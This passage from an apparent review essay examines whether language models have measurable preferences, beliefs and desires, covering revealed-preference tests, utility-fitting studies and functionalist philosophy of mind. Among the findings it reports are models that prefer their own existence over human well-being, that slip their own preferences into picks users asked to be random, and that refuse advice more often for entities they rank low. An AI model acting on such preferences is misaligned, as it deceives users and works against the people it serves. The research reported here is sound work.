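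Thoma (2020) replies, in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, that economists can accept a limited mentalism. They need to refer to the chooser's beliefs to describe the options correctly, but a preference can still be just a pattern in the choices among those options. Take someone who drinks coffee on most days and tea before an important meeting. If the economist describes the options as "coffee with no meeting ahead", "tea before a meeting" and so on, the choices fit a single ranking. The economist doesn't have to claim that the drinker ever formed an attitude towards such elaborate options, and most drinkers probably haven't.

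Critics ask how the economist knows to include the meeting in the description but not the color of the cup. Only the meeting changes the choice, presumably because the drinker cares about it and not about the color. If so, the economist is relying on facts about the drinker's motives without calling them that. This seems a fair criticism of the claim that economists can ignore motives, though an economist could still discover by experiment what changes the choice, without any theory of why.

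The second objection is that if a preference is only a pattern in choices, it can't explain them, because nothing explains itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few common patterns, so one utility function that covers a thousand purchases can explain them even if we cite no cause. Christopher Clarke makes a related case for treating "preference" as a technical term for what someone would choose in given circumstances. He points out that everyday talk of desires is often too vague to pick out a cause. For example, it is hard to say exactly what a desire for the government to do more about climate change would cause.

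Another defense, *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2023), gives conditions under which behavioral preferences can also explain causally. One is that many different underlying processes could produce the same pattern. Others are that the environment is a major cause of the behavior, or that it cannot be separated from the agent's preferences. Language models seem to meet these conditions fairly well, since the prompt strongly affects what they do. But then the model and the prompt together explain the choice, so an explanation that mentions only the model's preference leaves out the prompt.

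Critics of the causal defense ask what an intervention on a behavioral preference would be. With people this takes some imagination, but with a language model we can almost do it. Suppose a model picks coffee over tea in one session. In a separate session, it picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. The two choices fit together, as standard theories of choice under risk say they should. Now suppose a researcher forces the first answer to be "tea". The second session has no access to the first, so its answer stays the same. The first choice therefore wasn't a cause of the second, and whatever makes them agree must be something the sessions share, such as the weights or the wording of the prompts. This counts in favor of Dietrich and List's view that something lies behind the pattern, although it doesn't show that the something is a preference. (Functionalists would say that it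 is one if it plays the right causal role.)

### Early tests on language models

Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, a series of budgets to divide between two goods. The tasks covered risk, spending now or later, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that the average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

Andrews accepts that the test had enough power for its purpose, but notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests that richer tasks may be harder to pass. Researchers can run such tasks because a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue or a participant fee. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which assigning a model a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

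The theory assumes one chooser, but a model given two roles may be more like two choosers, so it may be unclear whose consistency a researcher is testing. Andrews recommends fixing the role for each batch of questions and counting it as a failure if the model answers differently when the same problem is reworded. Both decisions are sensible for training a model, but they assume in advance that a preference must hold across wordings and need not hold across roles. Because the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, Rawat regards the tests as diagnostics of a particular system and warns against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

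### Consistent about money, inconsistent about labels

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on investment choices. Each prompt offered two portfolios, A and B, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The model had to answer immediately with a single letter. For seven models with public weights, the researchers read the network's score for each letter. For the other five, which include GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly repeated each prompt and counted the answers.

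They begin by proving that the usual way of turning a network's scores into probabilities is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes the highest. At a temperature of τ, the odds of answering A over B are

P(A) / P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where u_A and u_B are the scores. It would be easy to read too much into this. It holds for any network that produces its answers this way, including one with random weights, so within a single prompt every language model "has a utility function". Buchanan and Foster recognize that the real question is whether the scores from different prompts fit together, and they used six tests to find out. Each is scored from 0 to 1.

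| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters offered | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favors a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one option gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Never ranks three portfolios in a circle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
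| Reflexivity | Splits its answers evenly when A and B are the same portfolio | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence | Keeps the same odds between A and B after the addition of a clearly worse C | 0.122 | 0.920 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table of results has 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

The models were almost perfectly consistent about returns and risks but often very inconsistent about things that shouldn't matter. For example, most strongly favored one of two identical portfolios. In most of the other tests, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove the effect of position. The high consistency scores therefore describe these averaged results, not the answers a user would get from a single prompt.

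Buchanan and Foster say in their main results that the favoritism has no economic consequence, since it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios a model picks. More concerning is their appendix, which reports how often the seven open models chose the same position after two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened 14% of the time when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of the time when the portfolios were about equally attractive. Position therefore matters most when the choice is close, which is also when we would most want to know the model's preference. Asking four of the models to reason in writing first increased the estimated position effect in all four, although Andrews cites other work in which extra reasoning improved consistency.

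Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is how strongly the model avoids risk. Every β was positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. To see what the difference means, compare a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% with one that has 12% and 30%. The riskier one has the higher V if β is below about 0.0076. By these estimates, Qwen should take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

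But when the researchers put the same information in a compact format, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, low enough to reverse the prediction. Llama 3.1 8B's fell even more, from 0.0091 to 0.00015. For these two models, then, β depends on how the prompt presents the information, so it doesn't measure a fixed attitude to risk. Other models' estimates were much steadier. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings, which makes a better case for calling its pattern of choices a preference.

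### What a passing score leaves open

If a model's choices pass a GARP test, then some utility function fits them, by Afriat's theorem. Andrews points out that no further test of the same choices could then show them to be inconsistent. Passing is significant, but very different processes can produce such choices.

A shopper who always spends half the budget on apples and half on pears chooses with perfect consistency. At Monday's prices this buys 5 apples and 2.5 pears, and at Tuesday's prices it buys 2.5 apples and 5 pears. The shopper may have weighed up the two fruits, or may just find an equal split easy to calculate. A language model might divide the money equally because worked examples in its training text often do. Even a model that always spent everything on the first good listed would have a CCEI of 1, provided that the goods always came in the same order.

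Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow their utility function with a β of 0.0045, and its estimated β on menus kept out of the training was 0.0046. Gemma 4, which they hadn't fine-tuned, had an estimate of 0.0045. We know a good deal about where Llama's preference came from, because the researchers trained it into the model, and a different target produced different choices. We can't tell from Gemma's estimate how its pattern of choices arose. The two models also behave differently when the question changes in ways that the utility function ignores. The fine-tuned Llama scored 0.987 for treating identical portfolios alike, and Gemma scored 0.000.

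A perfect fit doesn't settle the next choice either. At least two utility functions fit the shopper who divides the money equally:

- the square root of apples × pears
- whichever is smaller, apples + 2 × pears or 2 × apples + pears

If apples now cost $1 and pears $4, and the shopper still has $10 to spend, the first function predicts 5 apples and 1.25 pears, while the second predicts 10 apples and no pears. Observing more choices at more prices would rule out one function or the other, but only for prompts like those in the test. A researcher who kept the role, the order of the goods and the format fixed has no evidence yet that either function will still apply when any of them changes.

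## Do preferences measured in one setting predict behavior in another?

When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios in a more compact format, one model's estimated attitude to risk changed enough to reverse the predicted choice. Other researchers have tested much larger changes in setting. They ask a language model to choose between pairs of outcomes, fit a utility model to its answers, and check whether the utility model predicts what the language model advises, how it plays a game, or how well it performs.

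### Putting numbers on outcomes

Much of this research builds on *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other.

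They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks outcome x over outcome y whenever x's number happens to be higher, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model picks x about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the fraction is 0.5 and the figure falls to about 69%. To fit the model, a computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

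If a language model often ranked three outcomes in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of means would fit its choices well. Random answers would produce such a circle in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that circles became rarer as models became more capable, with a rate below 1% for the largest. Larger models were also more decisive, and the utility model fitted their choices better.

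Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models get larger, and that these are more than opinions repeated from the training data. Some of the values they report are alarming, such as a preference in some models for their own existence over human well-being.

The evidence for coherence is substantial. Two numbers per outcome summarize the model's choices among 500 outcomes well, although those outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. But the choices are hypothetical, and nobody receives the outcome the model picks. A good fit, like a passed GARP test, doesn't show whether the ranking affects anything else the model does.

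### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found the preferences stayed coherent when they rephrased the question, translated it into seven languages, changed the option labels or put unrelated text in front. Questionnaires borrowed from human psychology had given much less stable results.

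Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes instead. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. To take a made-up example, the seven steps might run from a drug that barely slows a disease to one that cures it. They then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If pₜ is how often the model picks step t over a particular statement, its choices pass when

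p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Across 16 model versions, only 59.5% of these sequences passed. The models did seem able to distinguish better steps from worse ones, because when two steps from the same sequence were compared directly, they picked the higher one 97% of the time. So a model might pick the cure over the weaker drug, but pick the weaker drug more often than the cure when each was compared with the same third statement.

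The test is strict, since a single changed answer out of 20 can make a whole sequence fail, but it would also pass a model that gave the same answer at every step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices also changed unusually little from step to step. I therefore wouldn't take 59.5% as a measure of how incoherent models are. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the step helped to predict choices they had held out. The AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, averaged 0.92, against 0.66 when they shuffled the steps.

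Ajayi and colleagues' results are more of a problem for the claim that coherence grows with scale. With reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. The smallest version, Nano, went from 25.3% to 58.2% when it could reason first. They acknowledge that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones. The two papers also measure different things, so circular preferences could become rarer with scale even if this kind of reversal doesn't.

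### The same choice inside another task

People rarely ask a chatbot which outcome it prefers, and such a choice is more likely to come up while it is doing something else. Trhlik and colleagues therefore asked five models to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models reasoned within that task before answering "A" or "B". In a fifth, neutral version, they saw only the question. The models made over 1.2 million choices, some about countries and others about 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues.

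The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts. The rank correlation between pairs of contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Still, about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. An exchange rate is how many times as much utility one outcome has as another, with "no change" set at zero. Suppose saving a life has a utility of 3 and gaining a million dollars has 1.5 in the neutral version, but the utilities are 3 and 0.6 in a Reddit post. The order is the same, but the life goes from being worth twice as much as the money to five times as much, so the exchange rate is 2.5 times as high. Trhlik and colleagues found that, for the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The figure was 1.69 for the small Llama 3.1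 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of this movement may be noise. The ratio of the largest of five estimates to the smallest can't be less than 1, so random error pushes it up, and dividing by a utility close to zero can produce almost any value. When Trhlik and colleagues averaged over pairs of contexts instead, the typical change was 1.55-fold. They also compared the effects of context and paraphrasing, but only on one model's rankings of countries. Context made a significant difference in 37% of the tests and paraphrasing in 10%.

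Even the order of preferences changed with context on some questions that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. The school essay rankings may have reflected what such an essay is expected to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or its prediction of what the user wants.

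### Advice, refusals and "random" picks

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences have effects that users might notice. They used pairwise choices and direct rankings to measure five models' preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the same models which of two entities a user should give money to. The advice closely followed the measured preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

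The prediction succeeded, but this is not very surprising. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and the second prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have made the models more likely to give an opinion.

The refusals are better evidence because the researchers didn't ask the models to express preferences that way. Models often declined to give donation advice, so Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user who didn't know the ranking would only find the model less helpful about some charities than others.

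Preferences were much less predictive of how well the models did a task. In one experiment, a correct answer to a reading question would help a user win money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred. In one, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model showed a weak effect in the opposite direction, and the other two showed none. Harder tasks that required software tools showed no effect either, although there were too few trials to detect a small one.

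Preferences can also influence a choice when the user has asked for a random one. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new sessions, they asked the models to pick one of two activities completely at random for a group of friends. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an activity's score correlated at 0.82 with how often the model picked it.

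Giving GPT-5.5 a clock to use as a source of random digits lowered the correlation only to 0.53, partly because the model often decided what the digits meant after reading them. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was 0.14. Most of the other models Betley and colleagues tested were biased too, though Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were not when they reasoned at length. The models may have picked what they thought would be best for the friends. Scores for the friends' welfare typically explained the picks less well than the preference scores did, but the two sets of scores were too closely correlated to rule out this explanation.

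### From questionnaires to games

Economists often measure people's concern for others by asking them to divide money. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 similar tests, some about the environment. The same models then played three games in which their interests partly conflicted with a partner's. The partner was a simple program, and the prompt included the rule it followed.

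Abels and colleagues described the preferences in both settings with one utility function:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between the two) + e × (benefit to the environment).

The weights m, e and the size of q add up to 1, and a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's money. In the tests, a was about 0.5 for all three models, so they weighted the partner's money about as much as their own, but in all three games a was close to zero.

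Suppose that each token contributed in a game pays 0.6 tokens to every player, and that we ignore inequality and the environment. If a is 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 and keeping it is worth only 0.5, so the model should contribute. If a is zero, contributing is worth 0.6 and keeping the token is worth 1, so the model should keep it. If the tests gave an a of 0.5 but the model played the game as if a were zero, researchers would predict that it contributes its tokens and then see it keep them.

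A player can also look selfish because it plans badly. Abels and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how far ahead a model planned and how often it chose at random. They also looked separately at the final round, where there is nothing left to plan. Even there, the models earned more for themselves than the tests had predicted.

Behavior in one game was a better predictor of behavior in another. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to one game and used it, without adjustment, to predict choices in the others. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming that the language model played ideally according to its instructions. But the prompt in these comparisons assigned the language model one of 23 personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment, and kept that persona in every game. The predictions may therefore have been accurate partly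 because the instructions stayed the same. The runs without a persona may be better evidence, since the low concern for the partner appeared in all three games.

### Working for a preferred outcome

People often work harder for outcomes they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' measurements on seven models, using outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

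The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would pay for a specified outcome. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome, with one from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the texts without seeing the outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman counted how often the text written for the preferred outcome won.

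They also ran several control comparisons on the same four tasks:

| Text whose wins they counted | Text it competed with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Written after a plea for the best possible work | Written without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Written after "you are world-class" | Written after "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
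| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for the ordinary outcome used in the plea comparison | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference overall, or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The controls show that the test could have detected an improvement. Judges usually favored text written after a plea for effort over text written after the ordinary prompt, so they could tell good work from bad, and the models had room to improve. The models also weren't ignoring the sentence about the sponsor, because their work got worse when it described a harmful outcome instead.

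Zhou and Ackerman checked some other explanations. Large differences in utility had no more effect than small ones, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't improve the work. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

A small effect is still possible, because the judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons and the win rates exclude them. The plea for effort also told the models what to do, while the sponsor only gave them a reason to do it. A model might respond to instructions and still have preferences that don't work as incentives. The results for harmful outcomes complicate Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion, since they show that what happens after a task can affect how well a model does it. But developers train models not to assist with harm, which could explain the worse work without any general link between utility and effort.

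### Refuted, or tied to a context?

Zhou and Ackerman interpret their result as showing that these measurements don't detect "desires" of the kind that motivate animals. On this reading, a model answers one kind of question consistently, perhaps because its training text contains stable associations between outcomes and approval. This would easily explain the donation advice, since the request for advice is a question about approval in slightly different words. The refusals might come from the same associations.

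If this view is right, the rankings should keep failing to predict behavior when a task doesn't ask the model to evaluate anything, and retraining a model to rank the outcomes differently should change its effort only a little. The random picks already count somewhat against this view, because the user explicitly told the model to leave preferences out. So does an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

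The other reading is that the preferences are real but affect behavior only in some contexts. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress preferences when a user needs good work. If so, the effect of preferences on the quality of work should grow when researchers weaken that training, or when it isn't clear what would help the user most. Preferences measured in a context should also predict behavior in that context. For example, utilities fitted to choices in Reddit posts should predict a model's recommendations in new Reddit posts better than utilities from the neutral question do. Researchers have to name the contexts before running the test, because otherwise they could explain any failure as one more context in which the preference doesn't apply.

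Only some of the results fit a simple rule that preferences affect which option a model picks but not how well it works. Another experiment by Betley and colleagues fits. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models' estimates moved towards that side. The games and the money transfers don't fit. In the games, the models were also picking among options, but their measured preferences predicted those choices badly.

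The evidence counts heavily against the view that a single set of values, with fixed trade-offs between them, guides everything a model does. Of the two remaining readings, the second seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of the refusals and random picks. But Slama and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations, and the same associations in the training text could produce both the ranking and the refusals.

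Changing the ranking and testing whether behavior changes with it would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues have already retrained a model so that its utilities matched the views of a citizens' assembly, and they report that the change carried over to new scenarios. Researchers could run Slama and colleagues' refusal test and Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition on such a model before and after retraining. If the refusals changed to match the new ranking but the quality of the writing didn't, that would support the view that the preferences are real but limited to certain contexts. If neither changed, the ranking would look like only a summary of the model's answers to forced choices.

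## What can behavior show about beliefs and desires, according to functionalism?

If a language model's ranking of outcomes guided its refusals as well as its answers, many people would say that the ranking shows what the model wants. They would probably say it has beliefs too, because a desire to save lives leads someone to donate to a particular charity only if they believe that charity saves lives. People routinely explain each other's behavior by beliefs and desires. Whether a model's behavior can be explained the same way depends on what beliefs and desires are.

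### From dispositions to roles

Philosophical behaviorists held that to want or believe something is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle compared such a disposition to the brittleness of a glass, which is only the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a hidden cause of its breaking. If behaviorists are right, a record of how a model would reply to every possible prompt would be enough to determine what it believes.

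Behaviorism may have few avowed advocates left, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason is an objection by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that what people do depends on what they believe, so a behaviorist can't define a desire without mentioning other mental states. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the example of someone who wants an ice cream cone but won't reach for one that they take for a tube of axle grease. Hilary Putnam added the example of "super-super-spartans", perfect actors who feel pain but have no disposition to show it.

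Even descriptions of behavior can assume mental states. Block points out elsewhere that the same movements might be a throw or a dance to shake off ants. Similarly, if a model wrongly writes that a museum is open, it could be lying or mistaken. A researcher who records the statement as a lie has already assumed that the model believes the museum is closed.

Functionalists, including Putnam and David Lewis, build the ice cream objection into their definition of a mental state. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain functional role, which consists of what typically causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states.

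### A small definition of belief

Functionalism defines beliefs partly by desires and desires partly by beliefs. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, shows how to do this without circularity. In his example, a detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The audience can follow this without knowing who X, Y and Z are, because the story defines all three by what they did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, then they are X, Y and Z.

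We can define a belief in the same way. Suppose a travel assistant has two unknown states, b and d, and that these statements are true of them:

- Reading that the museum is closed on Mondays typically causes b.
- A user's request to see the museum typically causes d.
- Together, b and d typically cause the assistant to plan the visit for another day.
- When someone asks whether the museum opens on Mondays, b typically causes the answer "no", with or without d.

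If T[b, d] stands for all four statements, the theory claims that

there exist b and d such that T[b, d].

Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. The belief that the museum is closed on Mondays is whatever fills the place of b, and the desire to get the user to the museum is whatever fills the place of d. We already understood every other word in the list, so the definitions are not circular.

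Lewis would use many more statements, namely all the platitudes about the mind that everyone knows. Most of them have to be true, but a few can be wrong. He also doesn't need a separate definition for every belief, because he treats believing as a relation between a person and a proposition, much as temperature is a relation between an object and a number.

None of the four statements mentions neurons or computer chips. Lewis allows that different species, or even different people, may have different physical states in the same role. Lewis's earlier *Argument for the Identity Theory* explains that we refer to an experience by its causal role, while a description of the brain refers to the same state by its physical details. A functionalist can therefore define a belief without knowing the hardware. But the definition isn't only about behavior, because it requires a state with that causal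 role to exist.

An outside observer can test some of this by changing the notice about opening hours to see whether the plan changes, or by removing the user's request to see whether the answer to the direct question stays the same. If every test comes out as the theory predicts, the assistant behaves as it would if it had b and d. But the observer still hasn't shown that the same state produces both the plan and the answer, since two unconnected states might each produce one.

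### Predicting a chess computer

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We can calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance), work through its program (the design stance), or assume that it knows the position and wants to win, and look for the most reasonable move (the intentional stance). By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complicated for their designers to predict from the physical or design stance.

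Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs to the computer lets us explain and predict what it does, not that it really has them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) went further and gave a test for whether a pattern is real. Describing a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if we do it dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, describing the bars and listing the specks takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one. Beliefs are real in this sense when attributing them captures a pattern in what someone does. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretivism.

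Dennett accepts that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person, predict her behavior equally well over the years, and still disagree about some important cases. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern exists in the brain, so someone who agrees with Fodor would expect facts about the brain to determine which observer is right.

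### The same conversation from a table

Block imagined a machine to show that no pattern of behavior is enough for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In the thought experiment, a team of programmers lists every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

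If the programmers have done their work perfectly, the machine's replies are as good as Aunt Bertha's, whatever anyone types. But Aunt Bertha is thinking, and Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". A behaviorist would have to call both intelligent. Block compares the machine to a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

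Functionalists can explain the difference. In the table, the reply about Monday opening and the plan for a museum visit are separate entries. We could change either without changing the other, so no single state has the causal role of b.

Some philosophers worried that judging intelligence by inner processes would be prejudiced against unfamiliar minds. Block replies that his argument rules out only some kinds of processing, so Martians who think quite differently from us could still be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that Block's machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behavior. That argument requires some difference between the machine's conversation and a person's, but Block meant his description to exclude any such difference.

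### How large would the table be?

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and we want a table with one answer for every possible prompt of 20 tokens. The number of entries is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store a hundred trillion answers. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights.

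But most of those prompts are gibberish, and nobody would expect a sensible answer to them. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table with 10¹⁵ short answers might fit in a large data center. Conversation makes the table impossible, because six such sentences from the user can form 10⁹⁰ different sequences. Block's own total for an hour of conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

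Block isn't troubled by this, since a definition of intelligence fails if an exception is even logically possible. But a researcher studying an actual model can estimate how likely it is that a lookup table would succeed. Suppose a table covers one in a thousand of the questions we might ask. The chance that it covers ten questions chosen at random is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If a model answers those ten questions well, we can be confident that it isn't just looking them up. But we have to choose the questions at random, or at least in a way that doesn't favor questions covered by the training data. People tend to ask common questions, which are more likely to be covered.

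Dennett suggested adding to the behavioral definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in size. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the added condition is about what happens inside the system.

Ruling out a table also leaves many possibilities. A system could combine a small table with general tricks, like Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions. Block also imagines a computer that needs no enormous table because it predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He doubts that it would be thinking. So when a model does well on new questions, we learn that it has some compact way of producing answers, but not whether it has anything like b and d.

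### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Several philosophers argue that language models have beliefs and desires, or might. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that they have desires. Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever rely on a list of features typical of desire, and that a system needs enough of these features, but not all of them, to have desires. For example, someone who desires something tends to do what they believe will bring it about, to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, and to notice information about it. Researchers can test for the actions and the noticing from outside, but it's much harder to see how they would test for pleasure.

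Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, and that these make it easier to attribute beliefs and desires to the models. They admit that behavioral evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but point out that researchers can examine everything inside a model. They think the evidence is still unclear on whether models use these representations to guide their behavior. David Chalmers has proposed "propositional interpretability", which means interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the museum is closed.

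*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies that skeptics use to debunk such attributions. One is to show that an ability isn't robust. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". Language models reliably answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and they have given the same answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. They seem to have learned the riddle rather than to be reasoning about the story.

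Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. A failure may also have a simpler cause. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not letter by letter.

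This is a fair reply, but it can't excuse every failure. If someone claims that a model understands the surgeon story but explains away each wrong answer, the claim no longer predicts anything.

In the other strategy, the skeptic appeals to how the model came about or how it works, for example by saying that it has no beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this undermines the attribution of beliefs only if the skeptic's explanation competes with the one that cites beliefs, and is better. Often the two don't compete. We can explain a person's action by their neurons and also by their beliefs, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may take some reasoning even though it is next-token prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues also find the skeptic's explanation uninformative, because it fits whatever the model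 writes. If we say that a model can work out what other people believe, we at least predict that it will do well on other tasks that require this.

They are right about the slogan. But McCoy and colleagues combined the training objective with facts about which sentences are common, and correctly predicted which messages GPT-4 would decode. So a detailed account of training can be informative, and may sometimes be better than an account in terms of beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that it probably is better when a model reports conscious experiences, because the model's training text is full of such reports.

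Other skeptics claim that the way a model is trained makes mental states impossible. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model's text can't be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict their words, or the ratings they give. This reply shows that the skeptics haven't proved their claim, but it doesn't show that models represent intentions.

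Grzankowski and colleagues end with a cautious view they call modest inflationism. On this view, we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models if the models meet the conditions of some plausible, undemanding account of those states, but we should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Their example is Fodor's account, in which a belief is an internal state with a content and the right causal powers. Behavior can make it more or less likely that a model has such a state, but behavior alone can't establish it.

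### Belief or acceptance?

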